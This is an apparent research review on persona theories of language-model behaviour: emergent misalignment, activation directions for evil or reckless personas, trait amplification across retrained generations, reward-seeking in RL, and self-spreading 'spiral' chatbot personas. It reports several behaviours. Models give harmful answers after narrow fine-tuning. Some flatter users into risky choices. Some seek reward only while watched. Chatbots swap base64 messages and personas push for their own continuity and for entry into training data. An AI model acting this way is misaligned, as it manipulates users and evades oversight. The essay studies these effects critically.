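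When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. So the axis seems to have a meaning before post-training. It also predicts some failures. The further a model was from the Assistant end, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature moved the models away from that end, whereas coding kept them near it.

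The researchers then stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end. This cut harmful replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60% without making the model worse at other tasks. They had tried many settings and reported the best, so the figure is probably a little high. The axis is also a crude measure of character. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers.

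### Fixing the persona in advance

Nadaf came closest to passing the whole test. Nadaf had a Qwen model process the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, lay largely along the same few directions. Nadaf saved these directions, called a subspace, before doing any harmful fine-tuning.

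Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0%, and removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to a model with no harmful training made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while adding a random direction had no effect.

Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The intervention may have blocked anything that resembles recklessness, so it doesn't show that a persona connects the bad advice to the broader misalignment. Nadaf tested only one model and extracted the subspace from a finished assistant, which leaves open whether the subspace came from pre-training. Once the misalignment had formed, removing the subspace eliminated only about a third of it.

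The table compares what the researchers located.

| What they located | How they found it | Before the bad behaviour appeared? | What happened when they changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic persona" feature (Wang and colleagues) | Compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning | No, though it was in the top 100 without misalignment tests | Adding it caused misalignment, subtracting it suppressed misalignment |
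| Evil vector (Moskvoretskii and colleagues) | Contrasted evil and harmless characters | Yes, early in pre-training | Adding it made the finished assistant more evil |
| Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Contrasted the Assistant with 275 roles | Yes | Keeping activations near the Assistant end cut harmful replies |
| Reckless-speaker subspace (Nadaf) | Contrasted two descriptions of one speaker | Yes | Removing it during training prevented misalignment, adding it caused misalignment |

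Researchers can measure something in these models, which already gives personas a much firmer basis than memes had. But the rows describe a feature, a trait, a scale and a set of directions, which may not all be the same kind of thing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined "persona" precisely and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more strictly as the set of characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Under this definition, the speaker's style can change with the situation, but their values have to stay consistent.

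### Do the traits hold together?

A vector for evil shows that a model represents evil, but a persona, like a memeplex, is supposed to be a set of parts that go together. Emergent misalignment is some evidence that the parts change together, since fine-tuning a model on a coding task also changes its answers about politics and money. The overlap Nadaf found between subjects is further evidence.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that models that behave harmfully don't always describe themselves as misaligned. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and showed each version two descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI. Versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports picked the misaligned description as the better match for themselves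 at least 96% of the time. Versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice picked the aligned description every time, yet they were harmful too. The version trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 92% of the questions.

The researchers then showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. The version trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but 14% when it was very harmful. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning doesn't produce one coherent malicious character. They also note that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a character will be.

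A defender could reply that a villain may deny being one. That might be true, but then the theory fits both a model that admits to being harmful and one that denies it. For the reply to yield a prediction, someone would have to work out beforehand which datasets suggest a liar and which suggest an open villain. It isn't clear why bad legal advice would imply more deceit than bad medical advice.

Costa and Vicente argue that if training only selects a character, the model should still play all the others as well as before. They had models answer 30 questions about morality as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers from the same character also became less consistent. They call this persona-model collapse, and suggest that harmful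 training damages the ability to represent characters as well as changing which one the Assistant resembles. But much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself, since consistency fell by 60% on average even with secure code, compared with 75% with insecure code.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They think the idea of an evil persona explains less than a simple measure of similarity. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the average of the harmful training data. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations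 of model and dataset.

Li and colleagues found that prompting a model to be evil produced evil answers with no relation to distance, the flatter pattern we might also expect from fine-tuning if it simply swapped in an evil character. They also rewrote training data in a different format while keeping the content. Data written as advice caused much more misalignment than the same material written as code, and changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average. Betley and colleagues' models were also more misaligned when the questions asked for answers in the format of the training data.

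The directions inside the models didn't always match either. In one model, the directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This conflicts with the idea that a single toxic persona is behind all emergent misalignment.

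The correlation is probably less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out a lot of noise, and reported the result from the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, so they may have left more room for an evil answer.

More importantly, distance predicts where a model will misbehave but not how. It doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to remarks about enslaving humans rather than sloppy answers on nearby subjects. It also doesn't easily explain Betley's control, in which the code stayed the same and only the request changed. Marks and colleagues never claimed that the Assistant is one fixed character in every context. So Li and colleagues have a good case against a complete switch to an evil persona, but a weaker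 one against characters that appear only in some contexts.

### Do stories about AI shape the Assistant?

If the Assistant draws on characters from pre-training, the AI characters should matter most, because the Assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI. Marks and colleagues worry that many fictional AIs are bad role models, and recommend adding stories about good ones. They cite the pre-training experiment by Tice and colleagues, which they summarize as showing that bad portrayals of AIs make the finished assistant worse and good ones make it better.

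The summary is right about the good portrayals but only partly right about the bad ones. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI started out slightly worse than the ordinary model, but was better after identical post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, the harm lasted when they added the bad documents only towards the end of pre-training. The effect of a portrayal therefore seems to depend on its timing, which the simple rule about characters leaves out.

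Tice and colleagues also found that good portrayals didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment. This doesn't necessarily count against the theory, because in the example with the two programmers, each insecure program multiplied the odds of malice by ten. Even if good stories initially made malice a hundred times less likely, two more insecure programs would cancel the benefit, and Betley and colleagues used 6,000. By the same arithmetic, however, those 6,000 programs should have made GPT-4o malicious nearly all the time, but it gave misaligned answers to only a fifth of the selected questions. Training is evidently not a literal weighing of evidence, and Marks and colleagues agree that describing it that way is somewhat too strong.

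The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't show whether the good documents created a character or just taught the model which answers an AI gives. It also used fairly small models and one training run per condition, because each run was expensive.

### What would count against the theory?

Language models make mistakes that no person would make. Some have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry", despite being good at much harder problems. Marks and colleagues respond by comparing these mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Marks and colleagues count neither case against the theory. The line would count against it only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character, such as passing a coded message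 to readers.

The analogy is reasonable, but it lets a defender blame almost any odd behaviour on a badly rendered character. Marks and colleagues explain in this way why some strings of gibberish make a model comply with harmful requests, comparing the strings to getting the author drunk. We could test such explanations by checking whether the model lacks the ability in question. If it compares 9.11 and 9.9 correctly when writing as a schoolteacher in a story but wrongly as the Assistant, the error isn't due to a lack of ability.

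They are more open about a bias in the evidence from inside models. Features that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, so researchers would mostly find the kind that supports the theory. This worry clearly applies to Wang and colleagues' work, because their autoencoder learned its features from pre-training text and had little chance of picking up anything new from post-training. Other researchers have found features specific to post-trained models. In one study these made up less than 1% of the total, but that figure doesn't measure how much they matter.

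Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their theory is. At one extreme, the Assistant is a mask over a model with alien goals of its own; at the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In between, a model might have a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers trained it to keep users talking, it could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim. Understanding every character would then not be enough to predict what the system did.

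An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a probability exercise and a program for poisoning a city's water, and stopped the text just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the side that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model it came from usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences affected the outcome even though the text was part of the user's message, which rules out the idea that the model is purely a predictor of text. But the result could mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters, and Marks and colleagues don't think it favours either view by much.

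Marks and colleagues think the theory might become less accurate as post-training grows. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so goals can arise without personas. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, and they say the theory didn't intuitively seem a worse guide by the end of the year. But a theory that can explain most results afterwards can easily give that impression.

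A fairer test would have supporters of the persona explanation make their predictions before any fine-tuning. They could use the base model to estimate which characters would write each answer in a new dataset, then predict which traits will grow and whether the model will report having them. Li and colleagues could make a rival prediction from distance alone. If the predictions based on characters were no more accurate across many datasets, or if changing the apparent speaker but not the text made no difference, then "persona" would be a label for what the training data had already determined.

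## Do traits fade, hold or grow from one model to the next?

Most of the experiments so far involved one model, or one teacher and one student. People who worry about values spreading usually have in mind a longer series of models, in which a slight tendency to flatter might become a strong one. Roe and colleagues tested this broadly by fine-tuning each model on its predecessor's text.

They used seven traits: a mystical tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, flattery, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and misalignment, which they taught with risky financial advice. Each series began with a seed model fine-tuned on a small set of examples of the trait. In each later cycle, they usually fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on text from the latest model, so only text passed from one model to the next. Another model scored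 the answers to twelve questions per trait from 1 to 100 for trait strength and coherence. Amplification again means a rise of at least 15 points over the seed model, in the fourth cycle or later.

### Copying the last model's text

When the models learned from chat replies, traits mostly held or faded. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each model learned from 250 or 1,000 replies, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least twenty cycles. Traits grew only in a few set-ups with very little data. "Lucky" grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 replies per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

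Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents, which are closer to pre-training text, from an opening line such as "Teenager wins national science competition". They tested three traits and four models and found amplification in 12 of 270 trials. In the examples they highlight, the trait grew when each model learned from 30 documents but held steady or faded when each learned from 50.

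Chance could explain much of this. Suppose half of a model's documents show a trait. In about 5% of random batches of 30 documents, at least 65% of the documents will show it, compared with about one in a million batches of 250. A model trained on a small batch may therefore learn from text in which the trait is much more common than in its predecessor's output as a whole, and the next model then starts from that higher rate.

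Chance is only part of the explanation. Roe and colleagues repeated several cases of amplification in chat replies with new random choices. When they kept the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats, and hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30. Something about those seed models seems to have pushed hopelessness upwards. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 repeats. This probably understates how often traits amplify, because some of the retrained seed models hardly had the trait to begin with. Two extra examples could take a seed model from barely hopeless to fairly hopeless, so a small change in training could leave nothing to amplify.

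Amplification usually ruined the writing as well. The luckiest model produced mostly emojis associated with luck, and a hopeless one kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, presumably because a developer would notice such output. But the flattering models stayed fluent while they praised people for stopping their medication or maxing out every credit card. The lack of a deterrent matters more for flattery because users may reward it.

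### Ten generations of owls

In those series, a reader could see the trait in the text. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait can also persist through subliminal learning. They fine-tuned Qwen models to prefer owls, then ran three separate series of ten generations, training a fresh copy of Qwen on number lists in each generation.

The first models mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first step, the trait lost on average about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation, which is slow for a signal hidden in numbers. However, Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because most of the lists those models wrote passed the filter for stray words. Of the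 eight starting models they measured, two wrote so many words that the filter removed about 98% of their output, so a trait could hardly have spread from them.

They also found that a trait can persist when a behavioural test no longer detects it. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt from the test, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl-loving models' direction on every question. Adding a student's shift to an ordinary Qwen model made that model mention owls even without the system prompt, though this doesn't show that the student would ever do so itself. A score of zero on a behavioural test is therefore weak evidence that a trait has died out.

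### Preferring the last model's answers

Roe and colleagues got reliable amplification with a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In each cycle, the preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who like newer models better. Each cycle also continued training from the latest model's weights instead of starting from a fresh copy.

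Under these conditions, "lucky" and "bliss" grew from cycle to cycle, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The models mostly remained coherent, according to the scoring model, although their sentences became very short. When Roe and colleagues started each cycle from the original model, the amplification mostly disappeared. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

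A rough calculation helps explain this. The gap is the difference between the latest model's trait score and the original model's. The calculation assumes that imitation moves a model's score a fraction *k* of the way from its starting value to the score of its training text, and that preference training moves it by *k* times the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The table starts with a gap of 10 points and sets *k* to 0.5.

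| Training in each cycle | Gap after one cycle | Gap after four cycles | What Roe and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the latest model, starting from the original | 5 | 0.6 | Traits mostly held or faded |
| Imitate the latest model, continuing from it | 10 | 10 | No clear amplification with documents |
| Prefer the latest model's replies, starting from the original | 5 | 0.6 | Traits mostly held or faded |
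| Prefer the latest model's replies, continuing from the latest model | 15 | 51 | Traits often grew |

A model that continues training by imitating itself already matches its data, so the training doesn't shift it. A model that continues training on preference pairs moves further from the original each time, which widens the difference between the next preferred and rejected replies. Starting again from the original discards the earlier progress. With plenty of data, *k* may be close to 1 for imitation, which would explain why bliss held steady when the models learned from hundreds of replies. The calculation leaves out chance, so it can't account for the occasional amplification in small batches.

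### What was being selected?

In plain retraining, each model has exactly one successor, like the participants in a transmission chain, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Any change in the trait therefore comes from transmission, including the 12 cases of amplification among the documents.

Preference pairs make replies compete. Suppose 60% of the latest model's replies mention luck and 20% of the original's do, for an average of 40% across all the pairs. The latest model's reply always wins, so the average among the winners is 60% and the selection term is +20 points. If the next model mentions luck in 70% of its replies, the transmission term is +10 points, because the model has exceeded the 60% rate in the replies it was trained to prefer.

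But Roe and colleagues chose the winning replies by which model had written them. Replies about luck won because the latest model wrote more of them, whether or not anyone liked them. The experiment therefore didn't test selection for spreading, which would require replies about luck to win places in the next training set because of their content. It also left out competition between text from several models, which happens on the web.

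Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another, and their results support that. Starting from the original model every time would stop the effects from adding up, but if users prefer flattery, each new model will still learn some of it from the latest preferences.

### Passing text down a chain

Some researchers pass only text from one model to the next, without changing the models' weights, as psychologists do with people in transmission chains. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started with 20 human-written texts and had models rephrase them, continue them or take inspiration from them, fifty times in a row. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

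They looked for cultural attraction by fitting a straight line to the data, final value = *I* + *s* × initial value. If *s* is 1, differences between the first texts survive to the end of the chain. If *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it started, which is the strongest possible attractor. For example, with invented values of 0.09 for *I* and 0.1 for *s*, a chain that starts at a toxicity of 0.9 ends at 0.18, and one that starts at 0 ends at 0.09. The attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, here 0.1.

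Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. Sperber would probably have expected the second result, since a model with more freedom to invent contributes more of the text itself. They also found that fifty steps often produced results that a single step didn't, so testing a model's reply to one human text can miss drift that builds up later.

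Other chains gave similar results. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how information becomes distorted as models repeatedly translate documents into other languages and back. In a preliminary experiment in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), stories changed in bursts separated by periods of stability. The word "magic" survived almost the whole chain of fifty models, while "learn" soon disappeared. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that telling models to pass on a message "as accurately as possible" may make the text artificially stable.

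These experiments are closer to the human ones than retraining is, but their scope is narrower. When a model rewrites a toxic story as a polite one, the story drifts because of tendencies the model already had, and the model itself doesn't become more polite.

This distinction may explain why an older result seems to conflict with the study of seven traits. Roe and colleagues cite Ze Wang and colleagues (2025), who repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on political articles it had written and found that its political bias grew. They also cite a theoretical argument by Ren and colleagues (2024) that repeated training will amplify biases a model already has. If models drift towards their own defaults, a bias that is part of those defaults should grow, while an unusual trait that researchers have just added should fade. But the studies also differ in their models, traits and training,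 so we'd need to compare an existing bias with an added one in the same series to know whether this explains the results.

### Competition within one training run

Reinforcement learning does involve competition between variants, because a model's answers to the same question compete for high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to this. Their population consists of all the possible pairs of a question and an answer, each weighted by how likely it is. Each pair has a trait score *s*, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight *ω*, its probability after one training step divided by its probability before. The average trait then changes by

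Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E(*ω*Δ*s*)

The transmission term, on the right, is zero for any trait we can read from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, because training may change how the model represents them.

They tested the formula on a Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice sums, each with a user's hint about the answer, and was rewarded only for correct answers. In different runs the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. When they were right at least half the time, the models eventually followed almost every wrong hint in the test, although the training never rewarded agreement itself. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". The covariance closely matched the measured change.

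The comparison with hitchhiking genes doesn't quite fit, because the trait may have been a useful strategy itself, rather than just accompanying one. A hint that is right half the time is better than a random guess among four options, so following hints could earn a weak model more reward.

The Price equation is true by definition, and calculating *ω* requires the models from both before and after the training step. The close match therefore shows that Soubki and colleagues could estimate the terms from samples, which is useful, but not that they could forecast the trait. With this choice of population, any change in which answers are likely counts as "selection", even the change in a student that imitates its teacher. The word doesn't mean here that any text got into a later model's training data.

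Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

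An invented example shows why that might happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice, and each round in which a strategy works multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.01. If all the rounds use one kind of task, a trick for that task grows about 21,000-fold, and so does a general habit of working out what the grader wants, so whichever started out more common stays more common. If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task equally, each trick works in only ten rounds and grows by about 10%, while the general habit still works in all 1,000. Even if the habit started out 10,000 times rarer than each trick, it would end up nearly twice as common as any of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, similarly concludes from a toy model that the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied training has to be before it takes over.

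Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward-hacking. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research defines reward-hacking as unintended behaviour that gets a high reward, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what would get a high reward and then doing it (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably catch it is seeking reward without hacking, and it may behave well only while it expects somebody to check.

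Good behaviour therefore can't rule out reward-seeking, so a more indirect test is needed. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users or developers want another. Teaching it only about the grader wouldn't be enough, because a model that began writing code in the style its grader rewards might have inferred that users like that style too. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and later versions acted more in line with what the grader rewards.

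vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect didn't appear. This was a project for a training course, and the two models differ in many ways, so it doesn't refute the result for o3. It does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek reward. The prediction about varied training could explain the difference, but only if somebody measures how varied each model's training was and doesn't just infer it from the outcome.

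Chance and a model's starting point probably also matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect which ones become stronger. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong started 60 runs from the same small Qwen model and let it choose its own rewards. The runs used the same questions in the same order, yet some produced a model that claimed to have feelings, one produced a Party loyalist, and others produced incoherent text. This was a toy project, and real developers set the rewards themselves, but it shows how far runs can diverge when the model chooses what to reward.

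### From small experiments to the web

Roe and colleagues' models learned from at most about a thousand texts per cycle, while pre-training can involve trillions of tokens, so amplification through unlucky small batches should matter much less in pre-training. Their finding that traits hold with more data might carry over, though they warn that it may not. Their preference experiments are closer to what developers do in post-training, but used one fairly small model.

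The web also contains human text, which the retraining experiments left out. Suppose 10% of human text and 50% of a model's text flatters the reader. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on roughly 24% of web pages. If 24% of the training data came from that model, about 20% of the dataset would flatter, and so would about 20% of the text from a new model that matched it. If the new model's text then replaced the old model's in the training data, the next model would flatter about 12% of the time. If 90% of the data came from models, the figures would be 46% and 42%, so the trait would fade much more slowly.

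Even this is too simple, because old pages stay online. A model trained years later may learn directly from the first model's text as well as from text by later models, so a trait could last for many generations even if each model copies its predecessor badly.

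## Are self-spreading chatbot personas evolving?

In the retraining experiments, researchers decided which text the next model would see. In a less controlled case in 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o began posting messages on Reddit that their chatbots had written, including prompts meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. If users reposted some of these prompts more than others because of their wording, that would be selection for spreading.

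Most of what we know about self-spreading chatbot personas comes from the software engineer Adele Lopez. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), she described "spiral personas", chatbots that seemed to wake up during long personal chats, took a name, and talked about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Typically, a user reported an awakening in April 2025 and by May was posting messages signed by both user and chatbot. By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but the chatbot's text.

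Many users also took on projects. They posted "seeds", short prompts designed to produce a spiral persona in any chatbot, and "spores", longer files that define one particular persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Some wrote manifestos with the stated aim of getting them into future models' training data. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a spiral persona. In an update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), she estimated that about 30% of cases led to a project.

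Lopez searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, without AI help in case an AI tampered with the results. This was a good way to notice a pattern nobody had described. But it could only find people who post in public, so it can't show how common such personas are in private chats or what share of them do harm. She considered certain alchemical symbols a good sign of a spiral persona, and if she also used them to find cases, her sample will look more uniform than the whole population. She saw few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the user or the model brought up spirals first. She thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, but she had no comparison group. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives her very rough estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025.

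### Was Sydney an ancestor?

One commenter on Lopez's post argued that people had already helped Sydney, Bing's hostile persona, get into training data, and thought spiral personas probably descend from a mixture of Sydney and other well-known chatbot characters. In February 2025, before the wave began, Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reported on an earlier example, an AI-generated religion with human devotees and its own crypto token.

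But Sydney could be a precedent for the spiral personas without being their ancestor. Inherited typing errors revealed the chain letters' descent. To show that the personas descend from Sydney, we'd want an equally arbitrary trait that passed to them from its transcripts. An interest in one's own consciousness isn't arbitrary enough, since any model trained on stories about AI might show it.

"The Ache", the personas' name for losing their memory between chats, is a better candidate for tracing descent within the 2025 wave. Lopez found the word very widely, but a commenter who had collected AI writing about self-awareness for years had never seen it. Lopez suggested that it might describe a real experience. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical essay, replies that the reports aren't independent, because the models share most of their training text and users were also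 copying one another's posts. It proposes training two models identically, except that only one sees spiral text posted after April 2025, and then asking both neutral questions about the gap between chats. If only the model that saw the text talked about an Ache, the word would have passed through training data, which would be transfer but not yet selection.

### The parasite as a piece of text

Lopez called many of these personas parasites because they seemed to spread at their users' expense. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, asks what this comparison predicts. Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. The persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a cold. So a persona could be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that harms people. A persona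 might even express distress because users work harder to spread a character they pity.

In biology, how much a parasite harms its host depends partly on how it spreads. A parasite that needs long contact between hosts spreads poorly if it kills them quickly, while one that survives in water can kill its host quickly and still spread. By analogy, Douglas expects a persona that lasts through months of private chats to become fairly harmless. Personas that spread through training data could do the most harm, because they can spread as long as the user is well enough to upload a manifesto.

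Douglas expected distinct strains within about a year, for example one suited to Reddit and another to long private relationships. He wrote that if the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. If the same personas spread by several routes at once, he would also count that as evidence against the parasite view.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of strains. The available descriptions suggest more uniformity than variety. In August 2026 TechRepublic described similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and different companies' models, and the users Lopez described often combined several kinds of project. But these descriptions mostly concern cases from 2025, so they are weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

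Douglas also warned that too few generations might have passed for strains to form. If a new variant makes up one in 1,000 seeds and gets 10% more copies than its rivals each generation, it needs about 73 generations to reach half of all seeds. That is almost three years if a generation lasts two weeks. A variant that gets twice as many copies as its rivals needs only ten generations, or twenty weeks. Uniformity after a year is therefore evidence that no variant has a large advantage, but some could still have a small one.

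The parasite view also predicts that features which help the pattern spread, such as pleas for continuity and campaigns for AI rights, will become standard, while symbols such as spirals will change. The pleas and campaigns were already common in 2025, so finding them now wouldn't show that selection favoured them. The symbols in Lopez's March 2026 update are the same as in her original post, but Douglas allowed that spirals might help the pattern spread, in which case stable symbols would fit his view too. Counting the features in dated posts month by month would test this properly, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

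New symbols did appear elsewhere. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that bots on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, had founded a religion called Crustafarianism. It would count as a new strain of the spiral personas only if it descended from them, and there is no known link. A person may also have been directly steering one of the forum's most prominent bots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*.

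Douglas expected that if developers or moderators suppressed spiral content, variants that evade the suppression would appear within months. Gioia (2025) reported in *Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God* that a pro-AI forum on Reddit had already blocked more than a hundred people who posted such content by June 2025. Unwelcome posters often set up their own forums, but this shows only that people moved. In 2025, Lopez also found two chatbots exchanging messages in base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to people but that any computer can decode. But a model might write in code simply because secret codes are common in stories about AI. To show selection, we'd need to see variants without the blocked features become more common after a ban. This would be hard to check, because the variants that evade filters best are also the ones researchers are most likely to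 miss.

Douglas was least sure of the remaining prediction, that cases would divide over time into mild and severe ones, with fewer in between. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak thinks that far more people have had something like a spiritual experience with a chatbot than have lost touch with reality (Pollak 2026). This fits the prediction, but most illnesses also have many mild cases and few severe ones. Testing the prediction would require measuring the same population at least twice to see whether intermediate cases become rarer, and nobody seems to have done that.

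So there is no good evidence for any of the predictions yet, and what little evidence there is on strains goes slightly against them.

### The decline

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and, after users protested, brought it back for paying customers within days. Lopez noticed a decline in spiral posting from that month. Users protested again in February 2026, when OpenAI was retiring the model a second time (Fortune, 2026). Posts fell sharply after that, according to TechRepublic, although Lopez said about half of the accounts she originally tracked were still active in March. People lose interest in most online crazes, so to know how much of the decline was due to the retirements, we'd want to compare these accounts with ones devoted to another craze of 2025.

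If the retirement did cause the fall, the fall is evidence about how many new personas each persona led to through seeds. Suppose GPT-4o starts 100 spiral personas a week without any seed, and each persona leads, through seeds, to an average of 0.2 new ones the following week. The total settles at 125 a week. Without GPT-4o, it drops to 25, then 5, then 1 in successive weeks. If each persona led to 1.2 new ones instead, the number would keep growing on other companies' models. A commenter on Douglas's post thought that new cases stopped appearing at scale when GPT-4o was retired, which suggests that each persona was leading to fewer than one new persona. Selection can still operate in a shrinking population, but with less time and fewer variants.

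### Four explanations

The parasite view competes with simpler explanations, which predict different things.

| Main cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training | Personas appear without seeds, mostly on GPT-4o, and new cases dry up when it goes | Fits well, but other models can produce them too |
| Flattery of susceptible users | Each persona reflects its user's interests, and less flattering models produce fewer cases | Partly fits, but doesn't explain the shared symbols |
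| Imitation among people | New users have seen earlier posts, and the vocabulary spreads through shared forums | Users shared seeds, but many cases seem to have started without them |
| Selection among texts | Personas resemble their own seed, and some seeds get reposted more because of their wording | Nobody appears to have measured either |

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, almost a year before the wave, so if its training was responsible, a later update must have mattered. Lopez suspects the 27 March 2025 update, because cases multiplied at the start of April. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, slightly too late to have started the wave. Pollak, in *Spiralware*, thinks the memory update and GPT-4o's flattery were likely causes. Lopez later confirmed that GPT-4o would take up spiral themes without a seed and with little encouragement.

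Other models have the same tendency to some degree. Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, so it can't have learned this from the posts of 2025. Anthropic had also found that conversations between copies of its Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards mysticism, sometimes with rows of spiral emojis. It looks as if many models can reach this state and GPT-4o needed much less prompting to do so.

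In that case a seed may be only a trigger, like the wobbly drawing of a five-pointed star. A commenter on Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while passing on very little information. Douglas also suggests that prions are arguably a better comparison than a virus. But if a seed passes on so little, there is hardly any inherited variation for selection to act on, so we have no reason to expect strains.

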